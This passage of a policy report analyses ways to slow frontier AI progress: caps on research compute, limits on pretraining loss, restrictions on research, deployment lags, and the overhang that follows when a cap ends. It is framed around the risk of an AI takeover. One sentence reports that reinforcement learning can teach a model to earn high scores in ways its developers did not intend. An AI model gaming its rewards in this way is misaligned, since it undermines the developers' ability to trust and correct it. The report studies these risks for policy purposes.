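| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a stricter limit of 15%, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve AI) by a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover, but would use it to prepare a more lasting policy.

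Any such estimate depends on how fast the company's total compute grows, because the cap is a percentage. Cutting capabilities research from 66% to 15% of compute reduces it by a factor of 4.4. But if total compute triples every year, as OpenAI's planned spending roughly did in 2026, the 15% share matches the original amount in about 16 months. If research depended only on compute, progress would eventually run about 16 months behind its old path. The delay would be shorter if human researchers, whose numbers the cap doesn't reduce, could make up some of the loss, so a year is plausible on these assumptions. If total compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the same cap would put research compute more than three and a half years behind.

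The immediate slowdown depends on how well labour can replace compute. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), software progress is proportional to

H^0.55 × X^0.45

where H is research labour, human or AI, and X is research compute. This is the case in which the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If labour stays constant, a 4.4-fold cut in compute reduces the pace of progress to 4.4^(−0.45), or about half. If AI agents did all the work and their output fell in proportion to the compute available to run them, labour would also fall 4.4-fold and progress would drop to less than a quarter of its old pace. The cap therefore becomes stricter as AI takes over more of the research, at least under this equation.

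Tadepalli uses the equation to reinterpret METR's finding that Anthropic's research accelerated over the past year. METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If this is right, a limit on research compute would slow progress more than one would expect from METR's figure. But outsiders don't know how Anthropic's research compute has grown, so the argument relies on what the company had an incentive to do.

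*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the same group, instead suggests minimum shares of compute for other uses. A company might have to spend at least 70% of its compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. It would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, which would give away any capability improvements it made there. Auditors would therefore not have to decide what counts as safety research. The government could adjust the minimums according to how fast capabilities rose.

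*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends a hard cap on total research compute, a progressive tax on research compute below that cap, and a per-run cap as a safeguard against evasion. Unlike a percentage cap, a fixed cap would not loosen as a company bought more chips. The tax would discourage companies from using their whole allowance.

One objection to these proposals is that governments could get more safety research without slowing capability progress. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In one scenario, the chance of a catastrophe is 75% if development continues at full speed. Taking compute from customers for early safety research reduces it to 51%. The tested rules that also cut capability research lower it by at most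 one more percentage point.

But Gan assumes that the regulator will accept only a limited delay to any capability, so we can't use the model to estimate the value of a long slowdown. Its results also depend on an assumed relationship between safety research and the risk of catastrophe, which nobody has measured. Gan disagrees with Larsen and Dean partly because their aims differ. Larsen and Dean want to slow AI progress and would give customers much more compute, while Gan asks how to support safety research with the least loss to customers.

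A research compute cap would also cover post-training. Reinforcement learning on a more capable model counts as capabilities research, and so does generating the many task attempts it requires. But the cap would hardly restrict extra computation for customers. In the example above, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%, and the company could use it to let models reason longer or to run several copies on the same problem. Customers would see better results even if the underlying models improved slowly.

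The cap would also leave some routes to better algorithms open. Researchers could spend more time on theory and choose their experiments more carefully. If the cap applied only to the largest companies, they could adopt methods from universities, smaller companies and public contests. Ideas taken directly from papers and software libraries gave the largest share of the gains in the NanoGPT speedrun. But capped companies might struggle to test these ideas in large models, since the tests would use up their compute allowance.

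### Limits on pretraining loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central passage. Developers would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to the monitors that now read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when log-perplexity, or loss, reaches 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's test set, but doesn't know what they will be.

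As explained in the first section, this limit is attractive because it covers better pretraining methods as well as bigger runs. But companies could still look for such methods, which would save them money now and be valuable if the limit rose.

Kaplan replied in December with Anthropic's own loss data and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that developers would have a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems. For example, a model may learn to earn high scores in ways its developers didn't intend. Developers could also spend the waiting time improving their training methods.

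Developers can also game a limit on loss by making a model worse at prediction without making it much less useful. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that never writes the letter Z assigns it a probability of zero. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the model's loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick, but a company could instead change how it splits text into tokens, or train the model to predict several tokens at once. The company might have legitimate reasons for either change, so it would sometimes be unclear whether it was cheating.

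Larsen and colleagues suggest having auditors read the training code and data, and briefly train the model further to see whether its loss drops back. Davidmanheim is sceptical of the proposal but thinks pretraining loss is harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

Comparing loss per token between companies takes some care even when the companies are honest, because their models may split text into different numbers of tokens. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 90. A model that splits the passage into 100 tokens has a loss per token of 0.9, while one that splits it into 130 has a loss per token of 0.69, which is within Pachocki's window. According to Davidmanheim, Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted limit would treat them as closer to the dangerous range. Dividing by the number of characters instead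 of tokens would largely solve this. OpenAI staff replied that such an adjustment is not hard and that they had not made a specific proposal.

The bigger problem is that capability can rise a lot while loss stays the same. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The larger GPT-4.5 was an exception. Nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 must therefore have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit on loss at GPT-4's level would have barely slowed the company then. It would restrict OpenAI much more today, because its loss has been falling about seven times faster since early 2026, according to Cotra and Denain.

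Ivanov's analysis of open-weight models gives a rough estimate of how much a limit on loss might slow progress. At fixed loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. If the same applied under a limit, the limit would at most halve the speed of progress (95% confidence interval 35% to 75% of the original speed). Capability would still rise by about 21 points over three years, nearly as much as the difference between GPT-4o and o3.

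It isn't clear whether this estimate is too high or too low. Companies under a limit would put more people and compute into post-training, which could raise the figure. But developers of open models can train on the outputs of more capable closed models, which the leading companies could not do. Ivanov doubts that the result necessarily applies to closed models.

Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone is enough to turn today's pretrained models into an AI system better than the best human AI researchers. That system could then help build still more capable AI without breaking the limit. They would still support the proposal as a first step, but would prefer it to include a limit on developing better pretraining algorithms. A limit on loss also doesn't restrict computation at the time of use, because the pretrained model's loss stays the same whether a reasoning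 model works on a problem for a minute or a day.

### Limits on research itself

In 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted an international agreement that would limit both training compute and research. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Owners of clusters with more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, would have to place them in monitored data centres. According to Barnett, also at MIRI, governments would also track new chips from the factory under the plan, inspect one another's compliance and restrict research that would undermine the cap, including research on better general-purpose AI and on training across scattered clusters.

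These limits are far below current practice. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used more than three times the permitted total. But GPT-3 used only about a third of that total, and gpt-oss-20b is a far better model trained with about as much compute as GPT-3. Because models can improve this much without more training compute, MIRI doesn't want to rely on a training cap alone. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to hold AI back for more than a few months.

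Forethought's work on scale-dependent methods weakens this case, because small runs may improve more slowly than the drafters assumed. If the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell only about 1.6-fold a year, as it has for GPT-2, the restrictions on research would matter much less, though they might still be necessary for a ban lasting decades.

A limit on research would be much harder to enforce than a limit on hardware. Eight H100s are enough to set a record in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the original transformer needed only one machine with eight weaker chips. Both are below the draft's monitoring threshold, so data centre inspectors would miss some of the research that matters most. Inspectors would have to monitor people instead, and Barnett suggests that governments could track AI researchers and interview them regularly about their work.

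Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government might hide a programme inside its military. Even an honest government would have trouble proving that it had no such programme. It would help regulators that only a few people can advance the frontier, since others might notice if a government recruited many of them for secret work. But this advantage would disappear if AI systems could do the research. A company could then keep its human researchers under full supervision while copies of a model looked for better algorithms.

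Restrictions would also conflict with the openness of AI research. Researchers at universities and companies around the world publish papers and code, and governments can't withdraw a method once others have copied it. Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. Governments would therefore have to intervene before publication, which would affect many people who don't intend to build a dangerous model. In the United States, the restrictions would also face legal challenges. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, that the First Amendment protects source code.

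Restricting algorithmic research would also sacrifice benefits, because the methods that make dangerous models easier to train also make useful ones cheaper. DeepSeek's compressed attention memory, for example, lowers the cost of both answering ordinary questions about long documents and carrying out reinforcement learning. A regulator couldn't ban the second use without restricting research on the first. Barnett would limit the losses by restricting only research on general capabilities and still allowing work on narrow, safe systems. That would protect research on, say, a model that predicts hurricanes, but not research on general-purpose models, which include many of today's most useful products.

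The agreement would let people keep using existing models, which would preserve most of the benefits they already have. However, longer reasoning could make a permitted model dangerous, and governments might then have to monitor how people use models as well as how companies train them. Monitoring use would be much harder because, as Barnett notes, training a frontier model can take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it may take only a few.

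A narrower way to slow research is to limit the AI systems that do it. Under one option that Lifland and colleagues consider, companies could use a model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. They could still train and sell newer models. This delay could slow research substantially, because models are quickly getting better at choosing experiments. In *TasteVal*, the compute efficiency of leading models doubled about every three months. If that pace held, a nine-month-old model would be about an eighth as efficient as the newest.

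A delay of this kind doesn't restrict human researchers or their experiments, and it would have had little effect in 2023, when AI did hardly any research. The models doing the research would also keep improving, since each new model would still become available, nine months later. A stricter version bars companies from using models above a fixed level of capability for AI research at all. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates research compute caps as about as good as these restrictions or slightly better, and describes combining the two as ideal. The cap would slow research immediately, and the restriction on models would have more effect later, as AI did more of the work.

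## What would happen when a cap was lifted?

Any of these limits on training compute could end suddenly. AI Impacts lists several ways this might happen: the law expires, developers meet the condition for lifting the limit, a court strikes it down, or a government repeals it for fear that a rival country is pulling ahead. Developers could then use all the chips and methods that had accumulated while the limit was in force.

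### Three years under a cap

Suppose a per-run cap of 10²⁶ FLOP takes effect when the largest training runs are that size, and lasts three years. Without the cap, the largest runs would grow fourfold a year, or 64-fold over the three years. If algorithms improve threefold a year, effective compute still rises 27-fold under the cap. If companies also keep buying chips at the old pace, they can train a model with 64 times as much compute once the cap ends. Effective compute then reaches 27 × 64 = 1,728 times its starting level, the same as it would have been without a cap.

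The next table repeats the calculation for slower algorithmic progress.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Rise in effective compute under the cap | Largest possible jump on release | Total after three years | Delay to the frontier when the cap ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 27× | 64× | 1,728× | 1.7 years |
| 1.5× | 3.4× | 64× | 216× | 2.3 years |
| 1.2× | 1.7× | 64× | 111× | 2.7 years |

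The last column shows how long a 64-fold rise would have taken without a cap. In the top row, the pace without a cap is 12-fold a year, so the rise represents about 1.7 years of progress. A three-year cap therefore holds the frontier back by less than three years, because better methods make up some of the loss.

Slower algorithmic progress makes the cap more effective, but it doesn't shrink the jump in effective compute when the cap is lifted, because that jump comes from chips. If algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, effective compute doesn't double in three years under the cap, but it could rise 64-fold at once when the cap is lifted.

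The 64-fold figure is an upper limit. A company that can't use more chips in a training run has less reason to buy them, and if its largest cluster only doubled each year, the jump would be eightfold. The jump probably wouldn't disappear, though. If computation kept getting cheaper at the pace Gundlach estimated, a company that never raised the budget for its largest run could still afford about four times as much compute after three years.

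Companies would also go on buying chips to serve customers, and could reassign these to training if the links between them were fast enough.

### Methods that need larger runs

The table assumes that each method works equally well at every size. Methods that help only above 10²⁶ FLOP would go unused until the cap ended, and their gains would then come on top of the 64-fold jump.

How much new methods would add depends on how fast their advantage grows with compute. If a new method broke even at the cap and its advantage then grew as fast as the transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, it would have about a fivefold advantage in a run 64 times larger. Effective compute would then jump about 320-fold. If the advantage grew only as fast as that of newer transformers over older ones, it would be about 1.2-fold, and the jump would be just under 80-fold.

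Lifting a cap would increase capability the most under the extreme formula from the third section, min(A, T) × T. In that example, methods had reached A = 32 while compute stayed at T = 10, so capability was stuck at 100. If the cap ended and compute rose to 40, capability would rise to 32 × 40 = 1,280, almost 13 times as high, with only four times the compute. Under the simple formula, A × T, capability would already have reached 320 under the cap, so the same increase in compute would raise it only fourfold, to 1,280. If a cap seems to have stopped progress, lifting it could therefore cause an unusually large jump, provided that researchers had kept looking for methods they couldn't yet use.

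Other methods would make the jump smaller, because they help small runs more than large ones. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with the best public recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had cut the compute needed 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for changes to the model and its training. But Patel and Han suspect that the data gains would shrink in larger models. A small model can store little, so its text has to be chosen more carefully than a large model's, which can include text of mixed quality. Heavy filtering also leaves so little text that a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times, which makes the model worse.

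If developers under a cap spent three years refining data for models of one size, some of their 27-fold gain might disappear in a run 64 times larger. If they lost a factor of three, for example, the jump would be about 21-fold instead of 64-fold.

### Catching up or carrying on

AI Impacts describes two simplified models of what happens after a restriction ends. In the catch-up model, developers quickly return to an underlying path of progress. In the other, growth resumes at its old rate, so developers never make up the lost time. AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere between the two but doesn't know where.

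In the example with threefold algorithmic progress, a year after the cap ends, a developer that returns to the old path has about 20,700 times its original effective compute, while one that resumes growth at 12-fold a year has 324 times its original. The second developer stays a factor of 64, or 1.7 years, behind the old path indefinitely.

To catch up, a developer has to pay for 64 times as much chip time as its last run used, though the price of chip time may have fallen. Companies have normally raised such sums in stages, with each generation of models helping to persuade investors to pay for the next. AI Impacts points out that better models also bring in revenue, attract researchers, produce useful data and help with research. A cap weakens all of these effects, which is one reason AI Impacts considers a full return to the old path unrealistic. The effects would weaken only modestly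 if algorithms kept improving threefold a year, since products would still get much better, but severely if algorithms improved 1.2-fold a year.

The chips must also exist, in data centres with enough power and fast links between them. The catch-up model assumes that companies build these data centres during the cap because they expect it to end. If they wait until it ends, growth can resume only as fast as they can build. A cap that everyone expected to be permanent would therefore leave a smaller hardware overhang than one with a fixed end date, even if governments lifted both after three years.

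Skill at large training runs is harder to stockpile. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Patel and Han explain that developers learn from the obstacles they meet as models and clusters grow. Training can become unstable, memory can run out and communication can become too slow, and much of the research on model design has consisted of solving these problems. Under a cap, nobody would encounter the problems that appear only in larger runs than it allows.

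Scaling ladders reduce this problem but don't remove it. A 64-fold jump is within the range of Marin's and Microsoft's forecasts, but a forecast of the loss assumes that the training run works. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in an interview that training Astra, the company's first model trained on more than 100,000 chips, was a real feat of engineering, according to 卜淑情's Chinese summary, *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型”，跨越了“应用门槛”*. A company that skipped several sizes would have to learn all the necessary engineering at once, and might prefer to take a few intermediate steps.

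A good historical test would need a technology whose main input grew steadily until an outside restriction temporarily stopped that growth. AI Impacts doubts that such a case exists. The closest case in AI is a stall in pretraining at OpenAI, which was not imposed by any government.

### OpenAI's flat years

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to this record, leaving out an unreleased internal model. In their fit, loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. This means perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%. The ratio depends on how one draws the lines, and METR gives a range of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet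 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news report.

Part of the bend could be measurement error. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small, and that the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which the chart may not correct for. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code and the test set consists of code. The extra code may not matter much, because Ivanov got nearly the same results for open-weight models with web text as with code.

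A bigger gap in the evidence is that OpenAI's chart shows release dates but not training compute, as Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*. We therefore can't tell how much of the recent fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

One explanation, set out in a forum comment by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had built up an overhang of its own. According to gw, Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. gw also calls it "basically common knowledge" that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. On this account, the company fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything its researchers had learned in the meantime, and then used its accumulated chips in a series of larger runs.

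The support for this account is uneven. Brockman was in a position to know, but the comment's link leads to a page of trending topics on X, and a company president has an interest in presenting a new model as the result of long research. For the failure to scale up, gw cites a newsletter from the research firm SemiAnalysis. OpenAI has not published the training compute figures that would settle the matter. From the labels on OpenAI's chart, gw guesses that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2. That would leave time for a new training run if the largest runs take three or four months, as outsiders estimate. In the comment, gw presents the account as the default explanation that others should have to disprove, but does not claim that it is certain.

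Some other evidence is consistent with this. A failure to scale up would produce a long flat stretch like the one in OpenAI's loss, and Brockman's remark about 100,000 chips confirms that OpenAI trained at a new scale in 2026. A commenter on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* had predicted that the first data centre campuses drawing a gigawatt for a single AI company, including one for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, would be completed that year.

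Mowshowitz notes, however, that GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a similar loss to the much later GPT-5.5. OpenAI could therefore reach that level well before the bend in the curve, at least by using a lot of compute. The flat years may partly reflect a decision to release smaller models that cost less to run.

The main alternative, that AI sped up the research, is a weak explanation for the start of the acceleration because of the dates. Any model released in February 2026 began its pretraining earlier, using even older methods. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude was leading hardly any of the company's research at the time. AI contributed in smaller ways, such as writing code, and OpenAI may have been further ahead, but it is hard to see how AI could have caused a sudden sevenfold change by then. It could more easily have kept loss falling fast later in the year. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects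 a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027, with AI contributing, which suggests that most of AI's effect is still to come.

If stored methods and chips caused the acceleration, the loss curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used them up. If AI research is the cause, loss should keep falling quickly or fall even faster. Less than a year of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

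Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, and METR concluded that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that METR thinks part of the difference may be that OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026 while Anthropic's kept falling. We would expect this if a stall had left OpenAI with a stockpile that Anthropic didn't have. If AI assistance were the main cause of the faster fall, Anthropic's curve should have bent about as sharply, since it also uses AI heavily in research. But two curves are very little evidence, and the companies measured loss on different text, so their slopes aren't directly comparable.

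### A jump in loss without a jump in capability

Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) nor METR's own capability index started rising faster in early 2026, though both should have if loss tracks capability. On 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR proposed an explanation, which Techkoll summarises. Models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use many output tokens, for example by reasoning at length. Getting better at using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays almost the same. Both indices capture this kind of progress because they let models use as many tokens as they need. OpenAI's models have also relied on the two abilities to different degrees over time. The researchers offer this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

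The history of the index fits the hypothesis. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, breaks the ECI trend down by company. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later, caused both accelerations. OpenAI's capability therefore accelerated while its loss was flat, and did not accelerate again when its loss began to fall quickly.

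Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up on several measures around the arrival of reasoning models, but not on one based on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. In that test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use external tools. The limit on attempts may give models less chance to use the skills that reinforcement learning improved.

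This also explains why OpenAI's flat years did not resemble a cap. Only pretraining stalled, while reinforcement learning grew throughout. The comment on *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* estimates that reinforcement learning had almost caught up with pretraining in scale by the time of xAI's Grok 4, and possibly GPT-5. OpenAI's ECI score rose more from GPT-4o to o3, at about the same loss, than the frontier normally gains in a year. A per-run cap that counted all training compute would have limited the growth of reinforcement learning as well.

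OpenAI also still had reasons to prepare for larger runs. Its products improved, so it could keep raising money and buying chips, and its researchers expected to use new methods at scale once they solved the technical problems. Under a long cap, developers might have fewer chips and less interest in such methods. If gw is right, the case shows that a company can store up research for two years and then apply much of it within several months. It doesn't show that capability would jump, since OpenAI's scores rose steadily both before and after. A jump could still follow a real cap, because developers would not have such rapid growth in reinforcement learning to fill the gap.

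### Does the later jump outweigh the delay?

Some people argue from the overhang that slowing AI down would make it more dangerous, because a cap would replace gradual progress with a sudden burst. Models could then go from harmless to dangerous before anyone had time to study the intermediate stages. AI Impacts rejects this as a general argument against slowing down but accepts several of its premises. It agrees that time is more valuable when dangerous models are close, because researchers have more capable systems to study and a clearer idea of the problems. It also agrees that smooth progress gives governments and auditors a chance to adapt, and that some of the benefits to society come only from deploying each generation of models.

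Overhang could also make a limit harder to maintain. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on the post by Davidmanheim, expects that if China stole methods stored up under a limit on capability, the countries observing the limit would probably abandon it. Larsen and colleagues are also concerned about leaks and theft, and add that a company could break the limit itself and quickly return close to the old trend. Methods are easier to steal than chips, so this danger is greatest under a limit on pretraining loss. In the three-year example, such a limit would hold back the whole 1,728-fold gain in pretraining, compared with at most 64-fold under a per-run cap.

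Even so, Larsen and colleagues argue that an overhang does net harm only if the faster progress after a cap is lifted outweighs the time gained while it was in place. They also point out that this faster progress may never come, because a cap could be permanent or governments could lift it gradually.

To estimate this trade-off roughly, suppose the dangerous period begins when effective compute reaches 100 times today's level and ends at 1,000 times, because by then society has either adapted or failed to. Suppose also that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that, without a cap, compute would quadruple each year. The table compares a three-year per-run cap with no cap, under different assumptions about what happens after the cap is lifted.

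| Scenario | Months until the dangerous period | Length of the dangerous period in months |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 22 | 11 |
| Cap ends at once, full catch-up within six months | 37 | 3 |
| Cap rises fourfold every six months | 40 | 7 |
| Cap ends at once, growth resumes at the old rate | 42 | 11 |
| Cap stays in place | 50 | 25 |

With full catch-up, the cap adds 15 months to prepare but shortens the dangerous period by eight to nine months. It does net harm only if a month in that period is worth more than about 1.8 earlier months. That is quite possible if AI Impacts is right about the value of late time, but nobody has measured the ratio. Raising the cap in steps adds almost 18 months and shortens the dangerous period by only four, so it does net harm only if a month in that period is worth more than about four and a half earlier ones. If growth merely resumes at its old rate, the cap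 adds 20 months and doesn't shorten the dangerous period.

The answer also depends on the level at which the danger begins. If the critical range lay below 27 times today's level, developers would pass through it while the cap was still in force, advancing 3-fold a year instead of 12-fold. The dangerous period would then last more than twice as long as it would without a cap, but it would end before the cap was lifted and the jump occurred.

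Dangerous models don't arrive earlier in any of these scenarios than they would have without a cap. For that to happen, the cap would have to produce better methods than ordinary competition does. Someone might argue that companies now neglect highly efficient designs because buying more chips is easier, and that a few of the designs they discovered under a cap would also work in much larger runs. AI Impacts is sceptical, and asks why a company that could make faster algorithmic progress wasn't already doing so. Staff freed from building large clusters may not be much use as algorithm researchers, and leading companies don't seem to lack money for research. The point about staff is weaker now that AI agents can do some of the research, though agents could also look for efficient designs without a cap.

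A cap could also do harm by letting competitors catch up with the leader. Catching up is much faster than leading, so several companies might reach the capped frontier before the cap ended. AI Impacts warns that a cap can use up a leader's advantage in this way. Once the cap was lifted, the companies with enough chips would all start from about the same point, and each would have reason to move quickly before the others did.

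Other ways of slowing AI down would create overhangs too. According to Larsen and colleagues, a company that had moved its chips from research to customers could move them back, and a company that had to wait before using its newest models could start using them all at once. AI Impacts adds that some measures, such as making compute more expensive or slowing the spread of ideas, need not create an overhang. It recommends that governments decide in advance what will replace a cap on training compute. They might raise the cap gradually, or require developers to pass safety tests before each larger run.
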